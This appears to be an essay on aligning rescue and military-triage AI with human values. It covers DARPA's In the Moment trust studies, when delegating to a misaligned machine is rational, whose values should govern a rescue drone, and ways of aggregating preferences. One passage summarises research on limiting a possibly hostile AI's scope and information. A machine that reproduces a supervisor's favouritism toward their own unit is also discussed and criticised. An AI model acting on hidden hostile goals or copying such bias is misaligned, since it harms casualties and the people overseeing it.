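The researchers then shortened the scenarios, added injury-severity scores and showed people the options each program had rejected. In the next study, alignment on the number of lives saved predicted trust and willingness to delegate, but alignment on quality of life did not. When the researchers changed how they scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, alignment on both attributes predicted both outcomes. Because they developed the new scoring method after seeing a disappointing result, this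 finding needs to be tested on new people.

The later evaluation provides one, although with different attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, recruited 75 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and analysed 64. They measured four attributes:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
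| Affiliation focus | How far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own unit |
| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found |

After measuring each participant, the researchers chose the profiles that matched that person best and worst. The participant then saw decisions from a program set to the best match, one set to the worst match and a baseline program, and rated their trust in each.

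Participants trusted a program more when its decisions matched their own, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several attributes together. Alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between the aligned program and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

These two results are compatible. Some people rate everything highly and others trust nothing, which weakens the correlation between alignment and ratings. A forced choice removes the effect of those differences, because each person compares two programs directly and even a slight preference decides the outcome. Participants also favoured the aligned program more strongly when it matched them more closely, so the 85% probably reflects alignment and not just a general flaw in the baseline.

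But the participants were choosing between two programs, with no option to keep the decision themselves, so the 85% doesn't show that medics would let a machine decide 85% of cases. The contractors' own accounts are inconsistent on this point. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the programme's target as raising the preference for aligned programs over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which is a much bigger claim.

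McVay and colleagues also tested whether answers to the written questions predicted behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move around and treat casualties in any order. They report that the attribute scores predicted the order of treatment, the choice of whom to evacuate, the triage tags people assigned and how they reacted to a threat. This suggests that the attributes reflect how people act as well as how they answer surveys. But the presentation gives no effect sizes, so these effects could be as modest as the link with trust.

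British researchers have since repeated the approach. In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes trials it ran at two bases in October 2025, first on desktop computers and then in virtual reality. Medics reviewed decisions they thought another medic had made, and learned only afterwards that an AI had made them. Dstl had not yet published results when it described the trials in March 2026.

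### From casualties to computer networks

DARPA had planned a second phase on mass-casualty events. By Kitware's account, the phase that began in April 2025 extended the work to cybersecurity instead, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping a system running. The aim of this phase is "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the program acts without a person approving each decision. Kitware is also teaching its programs to estimate which attributes matter in each case, because the plain distance formula treats them as equally important. For military medicine, McVay and colleagues suggest using the technology as an emergency back-up, or to help patients' representatives choose treatment that fits the patient's priorities.

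### Whether a trusted machine decides rightly

Experienced medics' willingness to delegate to a machine doesn't necessarily mean that it makes good decisions, because people with no medical knowledge also trust a machine that agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 untrained civilians. When a program made the same choice as the participant in a similar scenario, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The participants couldn't tell whether the choice was medically sound, so their extra trust must have come largely from the agreement itself.

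Medics know far more, but expertise doesn't protect against favouritism. Suppose two soldiers are bleeding, and each needs 20 minutes of treatment. One is the medic's comrade, who can wait 30 minutes for treatment to start. The other is from a different unit and can wait only 10. Treating the stranger first saves both. A medic with a high affiliation focus treats the comrade first, and the stranger dies. A machine that matches the medic does the same, yet it gets an excellent alignment score, earns the medic's trust and so succeeds by every measure in the programme.

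A defender of In the Moment could reply that the machine is no worse than the medic it copies, who would have made the same choice anyway. That is true for one medic and two soldiers, but Dstl hopes that one experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners and let them treat larger groups of people. If that happens, one person's favouritism would reach casualties that the person never sees. A defender could also reply that experts can reasonably differ about some attributes, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one, since either choice could save more lives. But the alignment score treats this attribute in exactly the same way as favouring one's own unit.

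DARPA (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The delegation tests measure only whether people are willing to trust it. To find out whether that trust is foolish, researchers would also need to compare the machine's decisions with something other than the medic's own choices. For example, they could count how many simulated patients survive, or test whether the machine changes its decision when the casualties swap uniforms.

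People can also misjudge how well a machine matches them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that such mistakes distort decisions to delegate. This is a risk in triage, because a medic who has seen a program handle a few cases has to guess how it would handle the rest.

### When a misaligned machine is worth using

A machine can also share less of a medic's values and still serve the medic better. Many people use financial advisers who charge more than they'd like, because the advisers know more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this kind of delegation is rational. In that analysis, the answer depends on how accurate the machine's beliefs are, how close its values are to the person's, and its reach, meaning the options it has that the person lacks.

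Handing every possible decision to a machine requires almost complete agreement with it. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the person must agree with the machine's preferences between actions even after learning exactly what it believes and wants. If they disagree about some pair of actions, a decision between those two will eventually go wrong from the person's point of view. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement, because the machine's better information may outweigh its different values.

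One of their examples involves a box that is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On average, opening it would lose her $12.50, so she leaves it shut. Bob can look into another box first, which tells him one amount that isn't in Alice's. But he weighs amounts by their square roots, so a loss of $400 counts only twice as much to him as a gain of $100, and he takes risks that Alice wouldn't. Working through the 12 equally likely cases gives these averages:

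| Who decides | Alice's average result |
|---|---|
| Alice, without Bob's information | $0 |
| Bob | $22.92 |
| Someone with Bob's information and Alice's values | $29.17 |

Bob's different values cost Alice about $6 a box, but she is still far better off letting him decide. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if she has to pay Bob $50 each time. That can't be right, because the fee is more than twice what she gains by delegating. Their scoring method credits Bob for avoiding losses, and the fee makes those losses look bigger. Their general point holds for any fee below $22.92. In another of their examples, with smaller stakes and a Bob whose values vary unpredictably, Alice does slightly better by deciding herself.

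The same reasoning applies to triage. Suppose there are 100 pairs of casualties, and one person in each pair needs help more urgently. An impartial medic working by eye identifies that person in 70 pairs. A machine with better sensors would identify the right person in 95% of pairs, but it favours the medic's unit. In 20 of the pairs, the more urgent casualty is an outsider and the other is a member of the unit, and the machine always picks the unit member.

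| | Right choices in the 80 other pairs | Right choices in the 20 pairs with an outsider at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial medic | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Biased machine | 76 | 0 | 76 |

A medic who cares only about the total should delegate, even to a machine whose bias the medic rejects. But all of the harm falls on outsiders, who lose the 14 right choices the medic would have made for them. The calculation shows only what is rational for the medic, given the medic's values, so the outsiders may still have a complaint.

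It also assumes that the medic has a fair idea of how biased the machine is. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI's goals match their own, and who can limit both how many people it treats and what information it receives. A cautious designer should first delegate the cases with the most uncertain outcomes, and add more predictable ones only if willing to accept a worse result should the AI be hostile. This makes sense because a hostile AI can do harm most reliably when it knows what its choice will lead to. The result doesn't necessarily support In the Moment's focus on difficult decisions, because a triage decision can be difficult even when the medical outcomes are clear, as when a comrade and a stranger have the same wound and only one can live.

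## Whose values have a claim on the rescuer

A medic may willingly hand decisions to a machine programmed with their priorities, but the casualties have no obvious reason to accept those priorities. The fire service that owns a drone, the people trapped in the buildings and the public that pays for the rescue may each want the drone to do something different. A person has standing if their moral views count when builders set the machine's values.

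### Why a survey can't decide whom to survey

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three decisions in basing a machine's ethics on people's moral views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum observes that writers on AI ethics have concentrated on measurement. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that alignment research has tended to consider a single human operator, a case in which the question of standing hardly comes up.

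Builders have to decide who has standing, meaning whose values count, before they collect any answers. Suppose a seaside town surveys its residents about whom a rescue drone should reach first, and someone asks why tourists had no say. The town could vote on including them, but it would first have to decide whether tourists could take part in that vote. Baum's historical example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with a vote among men. Builders therefore can't use the views they collect to justify their choice of whom to ask, and need a separate moral argument for it.

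Builders can't avoid deciding whose values count. A developer who writes the rules alone counts only their own, and one who runs a survey takes a moral position by choosing the respondents. A crowd may give better answers than an individual, as some people hope, but the claim is circular if "better" means whatever the crowd thinks. The most convincing reason to ask people is that, in fairness, they should have a say in decisions that affect them. In rescue, this favours including the people whom the machine might save or leave behind.

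Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, describes a related choice about which facts a machine should use. If a driverless car ought to treat grandmothers differently from other adults, it has to recognise them. A woman's apparent age is an unreliable guide, because some grandmothers are young and some old women have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a database would work better, but every car would then be surveilling the people around it. More data can make the right decision more likely, but it can also invade privacy and make the system slower and harder to explain.

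The choice of whose values to follow affects how much data a drone needs. If the people chosen want parents rescued first, the drone needs family records for everyone it might fly over, including people who never had a say in its priorities. If they care only about the number of survivors, a thermal camera and a map may be enough.

### What the machine should take from a person

Even with one person in charge, it isn't obvious what the machine should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possibilities. Suppose an officer tells a drone to search the school first, believing the pupils are inside, when they are in the sports hall.

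| The drone follows the officer's | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Searches the school | The school is empty |
| Intentions | Flies to the sports hall | The officer may intend something wrong, such as reaching their own child first |
| Revealed preferences | Goes where the officer's past behaviour points | Emergencies are rare, so past behaviour is a poor guide to them |
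| Informed preferences | Goes where the officer would send it with full information and sound reasoning | A well-informed officer can still be prejudiced |
| Interests | Does what is best for the officer | Other people's interests may conflict with the officer's |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, by some person's or society's standards | Someone has to choose whose standards |

The drone needs to understand the officer better to choose the sports hall over the school. But that understanding doesn't help if the officer knows where everyone is and wants to save the wrong people. Gabriel therefore favours following values in combination with the other options. For example, a machine could follow a person's directions within limits that protect everyone else.

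This leaves the question of who sets the limits. Gabriel looks for principles that people could accept for different reasons, and suggests human rights as a starting point. Gabriel doesn't think finding the true moral theory would settle the question, because reasonable people would still disagree and the finder would have to impose the theory on them. For a rescuer, human rights would support a rule that everyone's life deserves protection, but they wouldn't determine which of the two burning buildings a drone should fly to.

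### The case for the supervisor

The supervisor is the most convenient source of values. A moral argument for choosing the supervisor has three premises:

1. Someone must answer for the rescue, and the supervisor is the person in charge.
2. The person who answers for it should be able to foresee and endorse what the machine does.
3. Copying that person's moral preferences is the best way to secure this.

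Someone must answer for a rescue, but the supervisor needn't answer for everything. *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reports a warning by Harbers and colleagues that when a robot acts without supervision and causes harm, it may be unclear whether the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer is responsible. One officer watching 20 drones may not notice a choice until it is too late, and it was the fire service that chose the drones, the staffing and the training. Someone could object that only the supervisor can stop the machine during the mission, and that if everyone shares the blame, a victim's family may find that nobody accepts it. The best response is to agree in advance that the supervisor answers for what they could see and stop, and the service answers for the rest.

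The premise about foreseeing and endorsing combines two demands. Supervisors need to foresee what a drone will do in order to oversee it, but they don't need to endorse it. Judges apply laws they would have voted against, and fire officers follow protocols they would have written differently, yet we hold both responsible for doing their jobs properly. The reply is that life-and-death choices are different because it is cruel to make someone oversee a rescue they find abhorrent. This is a reason to let an officer step aside, but it doesn't give the officer a right to decide who lives.

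Copying a supervisor's preferences also isn't clearly the best way to make a machine predictable. A supervisor can read a published rule, such as "go where you expect the most survivors", but can't easily read a model of their own preferences. People don't always answer the same hard question the same way twice, so they may not be able to predict a machine that copies them. However, rules don't cover every case, and where they don't, a supervisor can probably guess more easily what a machine that shares their preferences will do. Medics also trust such machines somewhat more. These are good reasons to let the supervisor's preferences fill gaps between rules, but they don't show that the preferences should replace the rules.

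The argument also leaves out the victims. If all three premises were true, they would show only that copying the supervisor suits the supervisor. Baum makes a similar point about driverless cars. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants may go faster and pollute more, because the values of people outside the car aren't counted. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise asks whether a digital assistant should consider only its user. The question is more pressing for rescue machines because the people left out may die.

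The supervisor still has a good claim to some discretion on matters where either choice can be reasonable and someone has to decide quickly, such as whether to search for more casualties or stay with the ones already found. The supervisor is there, knows the mission and can change course. This discretion does not extend to favouring a friend.

### The rescue organisation and its professionals

The organisation that runs the drone is a natural alternative. It lasts longer than an officer's shift, it can publish its priorities before an emergency, and courts and elected officials can hold it accountable. It can also consult more widely than an officer can during a fire.

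But organisations have interests of their own. A fire service may want to protect expensive equipment, avoid lawsuits or report impressive figures. If its funding depends on the number of people it finds, it has a reason to search easy, crowded areas first and leave remote farms until last. Publishing its priorities helps because outsiders can then object, but they also need some power to change those priorities. An organisation therefore has a strong claim to set and maintain the rules, but a weaker claim to decide their content alone.

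Professionals have a different kind of claim, based on experience. Leiden University (2025) describes a commentary by van Manen, Smits and Fosch-Villaronga on firefighting robots. They point out that experienced crews rely heavily on intuition, teamwork and awareness of their surroundings, and that robots introduced without regard for this could disrupt their work. Experience may also help people notice moral problems. Churchill (2026), in *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, argues that a machine could reason well about ethics and still fail to recognise an ethical issue. People learn to recognise such issues over time, from mentors and a community. A firefighter who has turned back from a burning house has probably thought harder about that choice than a survey respondent has.

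But knowing what will save people is different from knowing whom to save. Surgeons can say whether a patient will survive an hour's delay, but their training gives them no special authority on whether a child should come before an adult. Gabriel points out that if a machine learns from a moral expert, someone still has to identify the expert.

The workshops that Harbers and colleagues held with rescue workers are useful here. By Battistuzzi and colleagues' account, 23 firefighters took part in three workshops, from which five main concerns emerged:

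- Robots could replace people in the most dangerous or physically demanding work, and medical staff might find it harder to assess or advise victims through a robot.
- People could expect too much of robots and use them for the wrong tasks, or expect too little and leave them idle.
- Robots could collect private information, such as images of victims or data on rescuers' stress.
- It could be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous robot does harm.
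- Robots could injure people or frighten them. Someone who is trapped, wounded and alone might find the sudden arrival of a robot terrifying.

These concerns also conflict. The researchers thought that the benefits of collecting data in a disaster largely outweigh the loss of privacy, as long as the data stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. Sending a robot instead of a firefighter protects the firefighter but may leave a victim without human contact.

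Fairness between victims isn't on the list. Battistuzzi and colleagues screened 429 academic papers and found only six that dealt with the ethics of rescue robots in any depth. Three of the six discussed fairness between victims, but none of those three used workshops. The only other paper that used a workshop, with robotics experts and potential users, discussed discrimination against male rescuers, who might be the first to lose their jobs to robots.

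Two groups of participants are too few to prove much, and firefighters may take fairness for granted. They may also have pictured robots steered by people, who would still choose between victims. Even so, a builder who relied only on these workshops could easily design a drone that protects firefighters' privacy but has no rule about which casualty comes first.

### The people in danger

Victims have the most to lose, which gives them a strong moral claim. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) mention two reasons for giving extra weight to the people a decision could harm most. One is moral, since these people would suffer the harm. The other is that they often know more about it. For instance, a wheelchair user may know that many people cannot follow a drone's instruction to walk to the roof.

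One objection to asking victims is that rescuers rarely have time, and many victims can't answer. Their answers also may not help. If a drone asks everyone in burning buildings A and B where it should go, most people will probably choose their own building, so the survey will measure little more than how many people are in each.

A common reply is to ask people in advance, when they don't know which building they will be in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a version of this idea by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a person imagines having an equal chance of being anyone affected. There are seven people in the two buildings, so the person's chance of survival would be:

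- If the drone flies to A: 3.0 expected survivors ÷ 7 people = 43%
- If the drone flies to B: 1.8 expected survivors ÷ 7 people = 26%

Someone who wanted only the best chance of survival would choose A. This is an argument for sending the drone there, because each of the seven people could have accepted the policy before the fire. The argument is weaker when people already know where they would be. Someone on a remote farm knows that a policy of saving the most people will usually send the drone to town, and can fairly ask why they should accept a policy that would benefit them only if they lived there.

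### The public, and what it asks of robots

Anyone might need rescue one day, and taxpayers often fund the service, so the wider public also has a claim. But it isn't clear who belongs to the public. Baum notes that elections routinely exclude children, although about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Excluding children would be awkward for rescue because one of the main questions is how much a child's life should count against an adult's. Parents can speak for their children, but they can't be neutral about that question.

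A majority can also be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of the people judging a system's behaviour are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will do harm. A rescue drone trained on survey responses would do such harm if most respondents thought that homeless people should be rescued last.

In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) tested what people want from a rescue robot. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into cold water and drift apart, and a lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others. Unlike in many moral dilemmas, doing nothing isn't an option.

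There were eight studies. Seven were experiments with 3,752 participants altogether, and the eighth was an open survey on the website of Finland's public broadcaster, which drew about 19,000 people. The survey asked how acceptable each rescue by a robot would be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very):

| | Robot saves the fisherman | Robot saves the two motorboaters |
|---|---|---|
| The motorboaters were drunk | 6.32 | 2.94 |
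| The engine failed and nobody was at fault | 4.93 | 5.10 |

People strongly preferred saving one innocent person to saving two who had caused the crash. When nobody was at fault, they rated saving one and saving two almost equally. They may still have cared about numbers, since people can find both choices acceptable and prefer one. The website also showed the story about the drunk motorboaters before the one about the engine failure, which may have affected some people's answers to the second. In a controlled experiment with 915 people, participants favoured saving the two when all three victims were equally innocent or equally to blame.

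The researchers also looked for other explanations. In one experiment, they reduced the number of motorboaters to one and varied how wealthy that person seemed. Wealth made a small difference, but blame still mattered far more.

Participants also judged robots and human lifeguards differently. In the first experiment, 216 participants rated the robot about one point lower on a seven-point scale when it saved the drunk motorboaters than when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was about 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Later experiments reversed the roles, so that a drunk fisherman had crashed into two sober motorboaters. Participants found it less acceptable for a human-like robot than for a human to save the guilty fisherman and leave the two innocent people to drown, by 0.69 points in a mostly British sample and 0.76 points in a Czech one.

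These differences are modest, and one experiment found no clear difference between human and robot lifeguards. But if they hold up, they weaken the case for copying the supervisor. A drone could do exactly what its supervisor would have done and still face more criticism than the supervisor would, because people forgive some choices in a human that they don't forgive in a machine.

The results also show why public opinion needs limits. Participants may have wanted to protect the innocent or to punish the guilty, and the studies can't separate these motives. Either way, a drone that followed their wishes would have to work out who had caused the accident while people were drowning, and it would sometimes be wrong. Even when it was right, it would be imposing something close to a death sentence for drunk boating, which no court would do. The public should help set priorities, but a priority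 isn't acceptable just because a large majority supports it.

### The developer and the law

Developers know what their machine can detect and how it fails. They can apply the same standard in every town that buys the machine. But nobody chose them to represent the people they affect, and Baum points out that AI developers come disproportionately from a narrow range of backgrounds. A company may also prefer whichever priorities sell best.

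Developers can't avoid influencing the outcome, however, even when they think they are solving a technical problem. Battistuzzi and colleagues describe an example by Brandão and co-authors in which a drone carries medicine from a base in the middle of a city and must keep returning to recharge. Searching near the base is the sensible way to find many people quickly. But if the centre is full of students, the drone mostly finds young people, who are more likely to survive anyway, and reaches older people on the outskirts later. The developer has favoured the young without writing a rule about age. Developers therefore have a duty to look for such effects and report them, but no special right to decide which are acceptable.

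The law has a better claim to authority. In a democracy, elected representatives make it in public, everyone can read it, and courts can correct it. It can also protect minorities from the preferences of an officer or a majority. But it changes slowly, differs between countries, and rarely covers choices as specific as the one between two burning buildings.

European Union law shows this last weakness. The AI Act of 2024 classifies software as high-risk if it ranks emergency calls, sets priorities for sending out first responders or triages emergency patients. Developers of such software must manage its risks, check their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act doesn't cover systems built exclusively for military use, such as a battlefield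 triage program. For civilian rescue, it regulates how developers build and test a machine but not whom the machine should save.

Germany tried to settle part of that question. In December 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had to protect disabled people from discrimination if a pandemic left too few intensive-care beds. Parliament responded in 2022 with a law that let doctors choose between patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. It ruled out age, disability and frailty as reasons, and barred doctors from taking a bed from a patient who still needed it to give to another. A group of doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the court struck it down, holding that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule. That left the matter to Germany's 16 states.

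A developer who had built the 2022 criteria into a hospital program would have lost the legal basis for them with the 2025 ruling, even though the court didn't find that survival chances were the wrong criterion. The constitutional ban on discrimination against disabled people also remained in place. Requiring a machine to follow the law therefore doesn't settle whose values it should follow. In Germany, parliament, the states, the doctors and the court disagreed about who had the authority to decide.

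### Following the job instead of a person

The proposals so far each start from what a particular person or body wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from the machine's role instead, and having it follow the standards that fit that role, whoever is using it. They point out that companies already train language models in much this way. The people who compare two replies usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally enjoy more, so their answers are evidence about a standard.

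For rescue, builders following this proposal would ask a lifeguard "Whom should a lifeguard save?" instead of "Whom would you rather save?" Someone can admit that they would swim to their brother first and still think that a lifeguard on duty should go to whoever is in the most danger. Under the proposal, a drone could also learn its supervisor's goals for the mission, such as searching the valley before dark, without learning the supervisor's loyalties.

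Role norms don't remove the need to choose whose values count, because people disagree about what a role requires. Some would say that rescuers should save as many people as possible, others that they should never abandon a person they have promised to help. Traditional standards can also be bad, and a profession may be slow to notice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society would have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance. Role norms do rule out some answers, since hardly anyone thinks a lifeguard's role includes favoring friends.

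### Four difficult cases

The table compares the possible sources of values in four situations where they are likely to disagree.

| Source of values | The shift changes | A victim refuses rescue | A foreign team arrives | The supervisor favours their own people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Priorities may change | Depends on the officer | The visiting officer's customs apply | The drone copies the favouritism |
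| Organisation | No change | Depends on its policy | Two organisations must agree | No effect, unless the organisation shares it |
| Professionals | No change | They usually respect a competent refusal | Professional traditions may differ | Triage training rules it out |
| People in danger | Depends on who is in danger | The refusal counts | Local customs apply | Outsiders object |
| Public | No change | Depends on public opinion | Local opinion counts | Outsiders depend on the majority's goodwill |
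| Developer | No change until an update | Depends on the settings | The same settings apply everywhere | No effect, unless the developer built in a similar bias |
| Law | No change | Competent adults can usually refuse treatment | The host country's law usually applies | The laws of war forbid it for the wounded |

Role norms would give much the same answers as the professionals, except where the profession itself has got its role wrong.

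If a drone copies its supervisor's values, a change of shift can change whom it rescues. Suppose the day officer gives a child's presence a weight of 0.3 expected survivors and the night officer gives it 1.5. The drone will fly to the five adults in building A if the fire starts at 7.55 pm, and to the adult and child in building B if it starts at 8.05 pm, after the handover. Neither officer is unreasonable, but the people in the buildings could fairly complain that their survival depended on the rota.

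Human crews already differ in this way, but we put up with it partly because nobody can make two officers think alike, whereas a fire service can easily give a drone the same weights all night. Some changes between shifts are still legitimate. If fewer ambulances are on duty after dark, the drone may have good reason to choose differently. A useful test is to imagine the two officers swapping shifts. If the drone's priorities would swap too, they come from the officers' personal values rather than from facts such as the number of ambulances.

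### A victim who would refuse rescue

Suppose an elderly man refuses to leave his flooded house, but the supervisor thinks that life is always worth saving and wants the drone to keep trying. The man's claim is much stronger, because the decision is mainly about his own life. If he understands the danger and nobody is forcing him, the drone should offer help, explain the risk and then go to someone who wants help. The same applies if he says "Take my neighbour first," because he can give up his own place in the queue, though not his neighbour's.

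The drone should be slower to accept a refusal from someone who is confused, very young or in shock. Robots can also frighten people, as Harbers and colleagues point out, so a trapped person who screams at a drone to go away may be rejecting the drone rather than the rescue. The drone should therefore call a human before it leaves.

An unconscious victim can't refuse anything, and hospitals face a similar problem with patients who can't speak. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that such stand-ins predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only 68% of the time. In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version, a language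 model trained on material such as the patient's messages and medical records.

Such programs could be more accurate than relatives' guesses, and they might spare relatives a painful decision. One objection is that a prediction based on similar people treats the patient as a typical member of a group. The personal version avoids some of this, but it needs private messages that the patient may never have wanted a hospital to read. Neither kind of program shows that the patient would have made the predicted choice for the same reasons. These objections are much weaker if the patient agreed to the program in advance.

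The case for using such a program to withhold rescue is far weaker. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unconscious flood victims would have refused rescue, and a program correctly classifies 90% of those who would have refused and 90% of those who would not.

| | Would have refused | Wanted rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts refusal | 18 | 98 |
| Program predicts consent | 2 | 882 |

The program predicts refusal for 116 people, and 98 of them wanted to live. Leaving someone to drown is also irreversible, whereas a person rescued against their wishes can often refuse treatment later. The drone should therefore rescue an unconscious person unless there is a clear and reliable record of their refusal. A preference predictor is more useful in hospital, where doctors and relatives have time to question its predictions.

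### A foreign team with other customs

Suppose a rescue team arrives after an earthquake from a country where people think the oldest should be rescued first, while most people in the country it has come to help would put children first. If the drone follows its supervisor, it will use the visitors' custom to choose which local people to save. The visitors do have some claim, since they are taking the risks and will have to live with what they did. But the local people will bear the losses, and they may not even know that the visitors' custom is different. The arguments from fairness and harm both favour local priorities.

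Local priorities can also be unjust, for example if local officials want the drone to rescue men before women. Gabriel argues that wide support within a society doesn't make an oppressive practice acceptable, and that machines may need limits that apply everywhere. Human rights are a plausible basis for these limits because people in many traditions accept them for their own reasons. Human rights would rule out putting women last. They give less guidance on age, since some people see priority for the young as discrimination and others see it as giving everyone a fair chance at a full life.

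The two sides should therefore settle the drone's priorities before it takes off. The hosts would choose among priorities that respect everyone's basic rights, and the visitors could refuse to fly under rules that don't. A rescue team doesn't have time to negotiate this after an earthquake, so governments would need to include the priorities in their disaster agreements beforehand. If they haven't, the safest temporary rule is probably to prioritize people by medical urgency and the chance of rescue, because both countries' medics are likely to understand it and it follows neither group's custom.

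### A supervisor who favours their own people

Most people think a father may save his own daughter from a river before a stranger. A supervisor who sends a drone to a member of their own unit first might appeal to the same kind of loyalty. But the father is acting as a parent, while the supervisor is controlling a shared resource in a public role. Casualties rely on a rescue service to be impartial in a way that strangers don't rely on a father.

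The supervisor could answer that rescuers favour their own people all the time. A town's lifeboat serves its own stretch of coast, and an army sends medics with its own troops. These arrangements are easier to justify because an organisation makes them openly, and they can benefit everyone if neighbouring towns have lifeboats and other units have medics too. But they determine where a rescuer waits for a call, and don't permit the crew to pass a drowning visitor on the way to a local who could safely wait.

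Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick soldiers on every side, and under it only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one before another. A military supervisor might also argue that treating comrades first keeps up morale and gets soldiers back into the fight, which might persuade a commander but conflicts with Article 12. A medic who breaks this rule for a comrade does wrong by the standards of the law, the profession and the casualty who has to wait. A machine that learned the habit from the medic would break the rule more consistently.

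## Combining the values of many people

Suppose a fire service has decided that its medic, its commander and the public should all have a say in where its drone flies. It still needs one policy, so it has to choose a method of aggregating their answers. Different methods can send the drone to different buildings even when the answers are the same.

### Three parties and two buildings

In this example, a program has fitted weights for each party with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences between scores into probabilities. Building A still has 3.0 expected survivors and no child, and building B has 1.8 expected survivors and a child.

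| | Weight per expected survivor | Weight for a child's presence | Score of A | Score of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | A by 0.9 |
| Commander | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.42 | A by 0.28 |
| Public | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | B by 1.4 |
| Average of the three | 0.8 | 1.03 | 2.4 | 2.47 | B by 0.07 |

Two of the three parties favour A, so a majority vote sends the drone there. Averaging the weights sends it to B, because the public favours B more strongly than the other two parties combined favour A. Unlike a majority vote, averaging reflects how much the public cares about the child, but it also means that one party with extreme weights can overrule two moderate ones.

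The service could also have each party's fitted model vote. If each model casts one whole vote, A wins as before. If each model splits its vote according to its predicted probabilities, A gets 0.71 of a vote from the medic's model, 0.57 from the commander's and 0.20 from the public's, so B wins by 1.52 votes to 1.48.

Counting the public as one party is also a choice. If each party has one vote, the two professionals will outvote the whole town whenever they agree, but if every resident has a vote, the town will always outvote them.

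### What the size of a weight means

Averaging assumes that a weight of 2.0 from the public represents four times as much concern as a weight of 0.5 from the medic. That comparison isn't valid, because the size of a fitted weight also depends on how consistently the person answered. If the medic's weights doubled because the medic answered more consistently, the average would favour A by 0.23, even though nobody had changed their mind. A 25% increase in the medic's weights would be enough to change the result.

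Averaging gives more influence to people who answer consistently. It can also reduce the influence of a divided public. If a program fits one set of weights to the pooled answers of many residents, their disagreements shrink the weights, just as inconsistent answers from one person would.

An obvious remedy is to put everyone's weights on the same scale before averaging, but there are several ways to do this.

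| Scaling before averaging | Average favours |
|---|---|
| None | B by 0.07 |
| Each party's two weights add up to 1 | A by 0.10 |
| Each party's weights have the same length (the square root of the sum of their squares) | A by 0.14 |
| Each party's weight per expected survivor is 1 | B by 0.53 |

People's answers don't show which scale is right for their weights. Even the seemingly neutral choice of setting everyone's weight per survivor to 1 gives extra influence to anyone who cares little about the number of survivors compared with saving children. A majority vote avoids this problem because multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number never changes which building they favour.

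### More than two buildings

Majority voting has a different weakness, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose a third building, C, is on fire and the parties rank the three like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | A | B | C |
| Commander | B | C | A |
| Public | C | A | B |

When three people vote on pairs of rescue options, there may be no overall winner, because A can beat B by two votes to one while B beats C and C beats A. This can't happen when people weigh only the number of survivors and whether a child is present, because the person whose exchange rate between the two lies in the middle always sides with the majority. It becomes possible when they also weigh a third feature, such as the chance of success.

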